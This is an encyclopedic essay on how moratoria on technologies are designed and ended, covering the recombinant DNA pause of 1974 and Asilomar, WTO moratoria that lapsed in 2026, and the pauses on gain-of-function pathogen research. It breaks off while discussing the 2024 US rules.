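# Moratoria on technology: how organisations pause by default, and how the pauses were later relaxed

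## What a moratorium is and what its terms must settle

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary stop on a specified activity. Governments, research funders, companies and professional bodies adopt moratoria when they want to stop something for a while but have not decided, or cannot agree, whether to stop it for good. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could defer payment, and it later spread to suspensions of every kind. In 1974, geneticists agreed to a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources. Most nuclear powers have kept moratoria on weapons tests since the 1990s, and trade ministers kept one on digital customs duties for 28 years.

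*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve moratoria from roughly the middle of the twentieth century onward. Herzog and Parson, both legal scholars, wanted to advise on a possible moratorium on deliberately engineering the climate, for which they had counted eighteen separate proposals. Most earlier scholarship described a single case. Of the three works that tried to generalise, two drew on two cases each, and Herzog and Parson thought the evidence in the third was perfunctory.

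Their sample includes only pauses that had taken effect, had caused significant debate in the United States or internationally, and had already been written about by other scholars. It probably misses quiet pauses that ended on schedule, and all five of its science cases are biomedical. Work on the design of moratoria has continued since, much of it still about the climate. Parson helped to organise the workshop behind the University of Chicago's *A Moratorium for Solar Geoengineering*, which used draft proposals for a pause to work out what governance the technology would need.

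### Bans, regulations and calls for a pause

A moratorium suspends an activity, which may later be banned, resumed freely, or resumed under controls. It differs from a ban, which forbids the activity with no expectation that it will resume, and from a regulation, which lets the activity continue within limits. A call for a pause is only a proposal until the people who carry out the activity, or someone with power over them, adopt it.

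In practice people blur these distinctions. The ETC Group, which campaigns against climate engineering, has used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to "consider" guidance against climate engineering, with an exception for some small-scale research. The invitation is not binding, yet many people call it a moratorium. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*, an essay that opposes a pause on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, takes this as a sign that moratoria generally come to be described as stricter than their written terms. The essay's only other example is commercial whaling, so the generalisation is thinly supported, but it is still a good reason to check the terms of anything called a moratorium.

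A moratorium can also begin without anyone deciding to stop. In 1975 the American health department issued rules requiring an ethics board to review proposals for federally funded research on human embryos. The board's charter and money ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so proposals could not be reviewed and therefore could not be funded. Herzog and Parson call this a de facto moratorium. It lasted until Congress replaced it with a legal prohibition in 1985.

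### Scope, actors and termination conditions

Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to settle three things, on Herzog and Parson's account: its scope, its actors and its termination conditions.

Scope is the set of activities that must stop. It can be too wide or too narrow, and both problems arose in the American debate over human cloning in the late 1990s. After Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, a federal commission recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years on cloning a child, and asked legislators to draft it narrowly so that other research could continue. A 1998 Senate bill went much further and would have made it a crime to create any human embryo with the technique that had produced Dolly. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against the bill, and a filibuster blocked it. Some states and foreign countries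 passed restrictions, but the narrowly drafted ones did not cover newer techniques.

In climate engineering, a harmless field test and a dangerous intervention differ only in size. Parson and the physicist David Keith therefore proposed two thresholds, a high one above which everything stops and a much lower one below which research may proceed. They left cases between the two to be decided later, when more was known.

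The actors in a moratorium are those who adopt it and those it binds. Sometimes these are the same people, as with the geneticists of 1974. A group that binds itself can usually enforce the pause only by persuasion, whereas an outside authority may control money or law. Even an outside authority may not be able to stop all the work. When the United States withheld federal funds from embryo research, work with state and private money continued. Just Security raises a related concern, that a negotiated pause would restrain only the states already inclined to caution.

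Compliance with voluntary moratoria has been mixed. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive material. Ten years later Russia dumped hundreds of tons of it into the Sea of Japan. When other countries complained, Russia's environment minister replied that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it. The United Kingdom had also planned to keep dumping, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. By contrast, every researcher complied with the 1974 pause. Voluntary moratoria on nuclear tests have also mostly held. France broke its own in 1995, but international protests soon led it to resume the moratorium.

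Termination conditions determine when the pause ends. Herzog and Parson distinguish three kinds: a fixed duration ("after 10 years"), an outside event (such as global warming beyond 2.5 degrees Celsius) and a decision rule (such as a majority vote at an annual meeting). Drafters can combine them.

The simplest condition for ending a moratorium is a date, though the pause can outlast it. In July 2021, after doctors had diagnosed Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in a second laboratory worker, five French public research institutions began a three-month suspension of work on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause the disease. One of the five resumed work in September 2022, while the pause stayed in force at the others.

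If a moratorium is set to last until an outside event, that event may never happen. President Clinton extended the American pause on nuclear testing until a comprehensive test-ban treaty entered into force. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until all 44 states with nuclear technology ratify it, and the United States had not done so when Herzog and Parson wrote. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), published in the Russian daily Kommersant for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, 179 countries have ratified the treaty but it is still not in force. The current American administration's approach has also put the voluntary moratorium in doubt, according to the same article.

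The conditions for ending a moratorium can also be too vague. The biodiversity convention's invitation was to last until there were "effective control and regulatory mechanisms" for climate engineering, but Just Security points out that even people who want good governance may disagree about what would meet that condition.

### What a pause is for

The right terms depend on the purpose, and Herzog and Parson sort their cases into three types on that basis.

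A *risk-management moratorium* suits an activity that may do serious, poorly understood harm, that nobody yet controls adequately, and that is growing quickly enough to make the problem worse. The pause gives people time to assess the danger and devise safeguards, so its scope must allow the assessment to proceed. People inside the field often support such a pause, out of real concern or to avoid harsher rules from outside. The moratorium succeeds if controls exist by the time work resumes and outsiders regard the decision to resume as prudent. The pause is only part of the reason for such a success, which depends mostly on the people who assess the risks and write the rules. Recombinant DNA is the model case. Herzog and Parson's counter-example is research on altered flu viruses, where scientists lifted their own pause in 2013 and the government imposed a broader one the next year.

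In a *principled-conflict moratorium*, at least some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes for one, so they accept a pause as a partial victory and a base for further opposition. The two sides share no measure of success, because what one gains the other loses. At most, a long pause may reduce hostility or give researchers time to find alternatives to the disputed practice, as happened when they found sources of stem cells other than embryos. Herzog and Parson count only the embryo-funding case as a pure example. Its opponents did not base their argument on uncertain risks, so no expert finding could have refuted it.

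A *bargaining moratorium* removes the temptation to act alone while parties negotiate. In the 1990s American oil companies were becoming able to drill in the Western Gap, a deep-water area of the Gulf of Mexico that neither the United States nor Mexico yet owned. Mexico lacked the technology and feared that the Americans would drain shared reservoirs from their own side. In 1997 the United States announced that it would lease nothing there before the two countries had an agreement. A treaty of 2000 drew the boundary and barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of it for ten years, a ban later extended to 2014. A second agreement, signed in 2012, set out how to share the reservoirs. This type of moratorium succeeds if the parties reach a bargain that both prefer to having none, as the United States and Mexico did.

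A moratorium can also succeed without a final settlement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 stopped states from making new territorial claims or enlarging old ones, and left the seven existing claims as they were. New bases could no longer strengthen a claim, so states had no reason to build them for that purpose. The claims are still unresolved, but they matter much less than they did.

Seven of the twelve cases fit one type cleanly. The other five mix motives, so their official terms may not predict how they end. The dumping moratorium, for example, was officially a pause for risk assessment. The first assessment, in 1985, reached no conclusion about low-level waste, so the parties extended the pause indefinitely and appointed a second panel. That panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm. Based on the official terms alone, a reader would have expected dumping to resume,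 but most governments had turned against it by then, and the parties banned it in 1993.

The Just Security essay predicts the same trouble over sunlight reflection. Some advocates of a pause there want to prevent the technology altogether, some want to wait for proper governance, and others hope that pausing deployment will make research acceptable. The first group would want a pause that is very hard to undo, and the last would want a short one with a fixed end. The essay concludes that states should drop the idea of a negotiated moratorium and declare that deployment is premature. Herzog and Parson's cases are some evidence against that advice, because it usually takes a mixed coalition to get a moratorium adopted. But the cases also suggest that a coalition that leaves its purpose vague in order to start a pause will have to argue about that purpose when it tries to end the pause.

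### How pauses end

The cases yield seven endings. More than one can apply to the same pause.

| Ending | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The term runs out and nobody renews it | Trade ministers failed to extend the pause on digital customs duties in March 2026 |
| Condition met | The event named in the terms occurs | The test-ban treaty's entry into force would end the American testing pause on Clinton's terms |
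| Vote | Members lift the pause under an agreed rule | A majority at a review conference may open Antarctica to mining, fifty years after the protocol of 1991 |
| Gradual exemptions | Permissions accumulate while the pause formally stands | US presidents allowed federal money for existing embryonic stem-cell lines, then in 2009 for new ones, under an unrepealed funding bar |
| Replacement by rules | The activity resumes under controls | Safety guidelines took over from most of the recombinant DNA pause |
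| Hardening into a ban | The provisional stop becomes permanent | The London Convention parties banned radioactive dumping in 1993 |
| Members leaving | Participants resume on their own account | The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom dropped their first test moratoria in 1961 |

Even expiry, which sounds like the simplest of these terms, can be complicated. The World Trade Organization (WTO) let two moratoria expire at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, and neither ending was simple. The first was a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which members had regularly renewed since 1998. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) reports that it lapsed because members could not reach consensus on another extension, though few countries are likely to start charging duties immediately.

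The second, one of Herzog and Parson's twelve, concerned intellectual property. It stopped members from bringing "non-violation" complaints, in which one country claims that another has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect, even though no rule was broken. Negotiators had ruled these out for five years from 1995 while a council worked out how they might apply. The council never made a recommendation, and members kept extending the pause for a quarter of a century. The law professor Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, stresses that it has "expired, not been abolished", and expects the main effect of its loss to be leverage in trade talks.

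What the expiry permits is now in dispute. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, the American ambassador, Barloon (2026), declared that members may proceed with complaints. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Pending the Moratorium* that the lapse does not make such complaints automatically available, citing the requirement that the council first examine their scope. Barloon also announced that the United States and more than a dozen other members would keep the promise on digital duties among themselves. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the wider moratorium was still lapsed when a later meeting of the WTO's General Council ended.

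By Barloon's count, 164 WTO members supported a compromise that would have prolonged both pauses to the end of 2030. The other two could block it because renewal required consensus. The suspension of mining in Antarctica, by contrast, does not expire automatically after fifty years, and if the parties cannot agree then, the presumption against mining stands. For that reason, the United States insisted on a way out. If a state proposes a mining regime and it has not entered into force within three years, any party may withdraw and begin mining two years after that.

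### Default, opt-out and exemption

Yaoundé and Antarctica differ in their default, meaning what happens when members can't reach a decision. For example, eight laboratories with one vote each on a common council might disagree about a new method of altering soil bacteria. Under a default permission, any laboratory may use the method until a majority suspends it. Under a default pause, none may use it until a majority allows it. The same four-to-four split would let the work continue under the first rule and keep it stopped under the second.

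Suppose the federation has chosen the default pause, and the coastal laboratory wants to run one experiment in a sealed chamber. The laboratory applies to the council, which grants an exemption, attaches conditions and asks for the results. The council can refuse the next request, and the pause still binds the laboratory in everything else.

The mountain laboratory opts out instead. The federation's charter lets each laboratory leave a common pause, and the mountain laboratory's own board votes to do so. The laboratory doesn't need the council's consent, and it may now do anything the pause had covered. If the common rule had been a permission, a cautious laboratory could have opted out by stopping its use of the method while its neighbours carried on.

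If the altered bacteria then wash down into the river that supplies the coastal laboratory's water, the mountain laboratory's choice affects another member. Such an effect is called a spillover. The council can weigh spillovers each time a member applies for an exemption. With an opt-out, only the member that wants to go ahead is certain to consider them, unless the charter has attached conditions to the opt-out in advance.

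## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause of 1974 and the loosening of its rules

The pause that Herzog and Parson treat as the model of risk management lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The rules that replaced it lasted far longer, and scientists and officials spent years loosening them.

Recombinant DNA techniques let researchers move genes from one species into the cells of another. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, apart from their main chromosome. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut plasmids and DNA from another organism, then mixes them. Some plasmids close with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts these plasmids into bacteria, which copy them each time they divide. The foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of a bacterium's total DNA, according to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes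 of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Talbot was an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

Scientists were worried about *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used, because it lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the step that would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975 and had to turn the scientists' agreement into rules, tells this story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

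By the summer of 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to do it. He gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for one day in April 1974. Berg recalled one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts "we'd tell people not to do these experiments".

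### The letter of July 1974

Three months later Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacterial plasmids, because many animal cells share DNA sequences with tumour viruses.

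All other experiments could continue. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg objected to the word "moratorium" because nobody could claim that every conceivable experiment was dangerous. The word still fits the two deferred types of experiment well enough.

The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Those conditions were vague, and the committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". But it also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Researchers who stopped in July therefore knew roughly when someone would have to decide whether they could start again.

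The letter was not binding, yet every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The eleven signatories included several of the people best placed to do the experiments, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique. The NIH funded most of this work, and researchers were already used to guidance from its committees. Some researchers went further than the letter. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped Type 1 experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

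The journal *Nature* left out a word when it printed the letter, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson concluded that the committee had banned his long-standing research. He replied that he wished the statement had been "presented less pompously".

The scientists' good will might not have lasted much longer than it had to. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements that followed the pause "were losing their hold on the scientists". The perfect record of compliance in 1974 is good evidence that a small field can stop for seven months, but little evidence about whether it could stop for seven years.

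### Asilomar: from a pause to graded precautions

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) puts attendance at 150, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg decided the final invitation list himself, and most invitees were leading molecular biologists. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the conference ended.

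The organisers confined the discussion to accidental biological harm. They explicitly excluded human genetic engineering and possible military uses of the technique (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, calling for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

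The three working groups assigned to draft proposals disagreed about how much caution was needed. The plasmid group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. The animal virus group's two-page proposal recommended that most work proceed under existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. Andrew Lewis, a member of that group, dissented because he wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers of foreign DNA. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now demanded an end to the pause without the plasmid group's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

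The evidence had changed very little. Nobody could yet show that the deferred experiments were safe, and the best way to find out was to do some of them. Participants at the conference therefore asked how well a laboratory should contain an experiment in case it was dangerous, rather than whether it was dangerous. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. By the next morning a group of participants had designed a safer virus on paper.

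The lawyers added some urgency one evening. One described the lawsuits that a laboratory accident might bring and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's formula, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the full provisional statement. Cohen complained that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

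The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk, from minimal to high, with precautions to match. For example, researchers who had been asked in July 1974 to wait before putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria could now go ahead in a moderate-risk laboratory, generally with bacteria and plasmids that could barely grow outside it. The organisers still wanted researchers to defer three kinds of work: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make harmful products. They expected to start strict and raise or lower the levels as knowledge improved.

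### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Permanent rules took another sixteen months. Many scientists wrote in about a July 1975 draft, and most of the critics thought it too lax. The committee finished a stricter text that December by voting item by item on three competing versions. Fredrickson then surprised its members by insisting on a public hearing, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

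The guidelines set a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK) for each kind of permitted experiment. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel.

| Level | What it involved |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, including safety cabinets for some operations |
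| P3 | An inward flow of air through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

The guidelines kept a narrow pause in place by prohibiting some experiments outright. They banned the deliberate release into the environment of any organism containing recombinant DNA, as well as work with toxin genes and with drug resistance that the recipient bacteria did not already have.

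At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the rules to industry. None of the 16 reached the floor of either house.

### Cambridge stops its universities

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about a total ban on recombinant DNA research. The ban would have covered both Harvard and MIT, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts. The council eventually called for a narrower measure, a six-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, while a review board of residents studied the question.

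According to Talbot, the board's members were a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council adopted their report the next month.

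Cambridge had in effect opted out of national rules that permitted the research. Those rules made it easier for the city to opt back in, because the board could accept them and add to them instead of writing its own. Fredrickson had feared a "Balkanization" of the research, with each town making different rules. Five other cities and towns, New York State and Maryland did act, but they mainly made the NIH guidelines compulsory, which Congress had failed to do.

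### Loosening the rules

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, Fredrickson thought they needed revision, but they barely changed for two and a half years. The NIH had promised frequent revision but had set no procedure for it, and officials now had to comply with environmental law and satisfy the health department's lawyers and an agitated public. In May 1977 opponents filed two lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and another to block an experiment designed to measure its risks. Blocking the experiment might have kept the government from learning whether the rules were too strict. The court refused the injunction in March 1978.

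The most important evidence for relaxing the rules came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Specialists there agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Further meetings examined viruses and plant diseases. The NIH sent its proposed revision to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held another hearing before issuing the new guidelines in December 1978.

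The revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It enlarged the national committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required each institution's biosafety committee to include two outsiders. Most importantly, it added the missing procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, the NIH would publish it for comment, the committee would vote in public, and the NIH director would decide. Officials then amended the guidelines about every three months.

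*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), describes the larger steps in relaxing the rules. In January 1980 the NIH lowered physical containment for many experiments with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, and many researchers using the strain now notified their local committee instead of sending the NIH details of their work. In November it reduced the requirements for more kinds of host cell. In July 1981, after a letter from representatives of the local committees, it exempted research with K-12 altogether, along with a few other host systems.

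About 80 percent of all studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption probably covered well over half of the field. The exact share is uncertain because some of those studies may have stayed under the rules. The National Institutes of Health's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, a later version of the exemption, excludes strains with plasmids or viruses that readily carry genes into other bacteria, as well as certain listed experiments.

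Officials based these later steps partly on experiments and partly on experience. The NIH had published a plan for testing the risks in 1979 and held a workshop on the subject in April 1980. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard.

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, thought the time for compulsory rules had passed. In April 1981 he and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the national committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Some experiments would still need advance approval from either the NIH or a local committee.

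By 1990 the national committee was considering experiments that put recombinant genes into patients. In 1996 the NIH director proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval of such experiments to the Food and Drug Administration (Federal Register, 1996). Some form of national oversight continued until 2019, when the NIH removed three mechanisms for guidance, monitoring and review. Cargill (2026), in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, considers the change worrying for newer techniques and uses transplants of animal organs into people as a test case. The concern is reasonable, because decades of safe work with a weakened gut bacterium are poor evidence about the risks of such transplants.

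### Did the pause work?

The safe record of recombinant DNA research can't by itself confirm the standard account, in which scientists noticed a danger early, stopped, agreed on precautions and then proceeded safely. The record would look the same if there had never been any danger. But if containment had been preventing serious harm from K-12 experiments, some of that harm should have appeared after the NIH exempted them in 1981, and Fredrickson reported in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had materialised. The original estimate of risk was therefore almost certainly too high for the most common experiments.

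Some of the reasons for thinking so were already available in 1975. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report included similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health added that foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that an altered strain that makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival will fall to one part in a million after about 200 generations, or little more than eight days if each generation takes an hour. An important exception is a gene that helps the bacterium survive, such as one for antibiotic resistance, which Type 1 of the 1974 letter covered.

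Fredrickson came to think that the scientists should have consulted more experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. This is a criticism of the guidelines more than of the pause. In July 1974 scientists had little experimental data on the hazards, and waiting seven months to consult others did little harm. The 1976 guidelines did more harm, because they wrote an uncertain estimate into detailed rules with no quick way to correct it.

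The pause also had some benefits that did not depend on the feared organisms being real. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some still sucked cultures into cotton-plugged glass tubes by mouth. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both count the spread of better physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results.

Berg seems to have found it hard to weigh the value of raising the alarm against the threats of regulation and public outcry that followed. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted it.

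### Who set the question

Critics of Asilomar argue that scientists kept control of their field by reducing a social question to a technical one. Considerable evidence supports them. The people who wanted to do the experiments chose the participants and set an agenda that left out human genetic engineering and weapons. Science for the People told them at the time that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. Fredrickson, who sympathised with the organisers, writes that the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

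Defenders reply that the arrangement worked. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016), written after the American government had paused funding for some influenza experiments, cites the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. In *Innovation and biotechnology*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, Smyth and Pavlovich praise the rules as the work of the best minds in the field, based on the most accurate science available. They blame later, politically motivated regulation for holding back crops and medicines.

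In their praise, they overlook the absence of infection specialists from the guest list. The narrow list also worked against the researchers, by helping to saddle them with stricter rules than the evidence required. This was not pure self-regulation either, because the NIH controlled the money and Fredrickson opened the drafts to public criticism. Two laymen, a professor of government and a bioethicist, joined the national committee in 1976, and the 1978 revision brought more outsiders onto both the national and the local committees.

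A better defence of the narrow agenda is that the conference might never have ended the pause if it had needed to settle the ethics of altering human beings before anyone could splice a virus gene into a bacterium. Some of the excluded subjects also reached the NIH committee later. In June 1982 its members considered a rule against using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, but declined to add one because they thought the international convention of 1972 already covered it. By 1990 they were reviewing the transfer of genes into patients.

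Even so, the Cambridge board's decision is evidence that the scientists did not have to keep the public out to get back to work. Seven residents with no background in the subject listened to the arguments for 75 hours and let the research resume on nearly the same terms as the experts had chosen.

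## Dangerous pathogen research: pauses lifted, replaced and imposed again

In 2012 influenza researchers stopped some of their own experiments, as scientists had done in 1974. They discussed safeguards and ended the pause a year later. The American government stopped funding similar work in 2014, allowed it again in 2017 and suspended it again in 2025. That suspension was still in force in mid-November 2026.

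The disputed work is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other microbe so that it gains a trait, such as the ability to spread more easily or cause worse disease.

### The researchers' pause of 2012

In late 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam each submitted a paper about an altered H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. *Science and Security*, an explainer from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that viruses which spread easily among ferrets often spread easily among people. H5N1 had caused only about 600 known human cases since 2003, mostly through contact with poultry, but up to 60 percent of those patients had died.

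The journals consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government. David Relman, a microbiologist who sat on the board, recalls in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (The New Atlantis) that its members at first unanimously recommended leaving out the exact mutations. The board later reversed its recommendation, and both papers appeared in spring 2012 with some revisions.

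While that argument was going on, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the signatories agreed to stop research that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread among ferrets. Other work on H5N1 could continue.

Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other organisers had worried that a government might step in, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, published on the day by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The leaders of the NIH, which had funded both studies, praised the researchers for their responsibility.

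The 60 days ended in March, but the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review their safety rules. By October the three main organisers wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that researchers with permission from their governments and institutions should resume the work.

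Governments had reached different conclusions by then. A Dutch commission had advised that the conditions in Fouchier's original permit, which required an enhanced version of the second-highest safety level, were still adequate. Canada's public health agency required the highest level for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. In the United States, the NIH committee that had once written the recombinant DNA guidelines recommended extra precautions, including a vaccine for staff and a rule that nobody work alone. According to FAS, it decided against requiring the highest level because only a few laboratories in the world would have qualified.

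In January 2013, forty researchers declared the pause over in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). They considered its aims met in some countries and nearly met in others, so work could resume only where the authorities had settled their rules. The United States had not yet settled its rules (Science News, *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*). The US government published two documents on risky research the next month, but the health department was still working out how to decide which experiments to fund (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

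The pause therefore ended country by country. Dutch researchers did not have to wait for the US government, but a flu virus that escaped from a laboratory in Rotterdam could reach countries whose governments had not yet agreed to the work.

### Washington withholds the money

In the summer of 2014 American officials disclosed a series of laboratory accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Virologists had argued that good laboratories could contain dangerous microbes, and these were among the best-resourced laboratories in the country, though neither incident involved gain-of-function research.

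That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make those viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. Officials also asked researchers who already had public or private money for such work to stop voluntarily.

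This pause was broader than the one in 2012, which covered only H5N1, and its scope was less clear. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he would comply once he understood which of his projects it affected.

The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The NIH granted several exemptions, notably for developing laboratory animals in which to test drugs and vaccines against MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. Researchers lacked a good small animal for these tests. The exemptions narrowed an order that had been too broad, but the pause continued.

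The White House said it would wait for advice from the biosecurity board and the National Research Council before deciding whether and how to lift the pause. It expected that advice within a year. The NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the dangers of the research, including accidents and theft, with its likely benefits. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need more oversight.

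In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on reviewing that subset. In December the health department adopted a framework based on the guidance, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the framework, a funding agency had to refer a proposal to a health department panel if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that might start a pandemic. The panel weighed risks and benefits and advised on whether to fund the work. The definition of an enhanced pathogen excluded surveillance of natural viruses and routine production of vaccine strains.

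On paper, this was the outcome Herzog and Parson hoped for from a risk-management moratorium, with controls in place before work resumed. But the panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the following years. Few projects may have been dangerous enough to qualify, or the agencies funding the research may have referred too few of them. Outsiders had little information to help them tell which explanation was right.

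### Why the pause came back

Covid-19 turned a specialist argument into a national one, as many people came to suspect that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Most scientists still think it probably came from animals, as The New Atlantis acknowledges, but several American agencies have endorsed the laboratory explanation with low or moderate confidence. American money had also paid for work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid, and concern about this helped produce new rules in May 2024, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

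The 2024 rules expanded the number of studies that needed special review, though by less than officials had proposed the year before. They banned no category of research, and even recreating extinct pathogens was only to receive the highest level of scrutiny. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had criticised federal policy for years, gave the rules an A minus. He was mainly disappointed that the public would still learn little about the risky projects.

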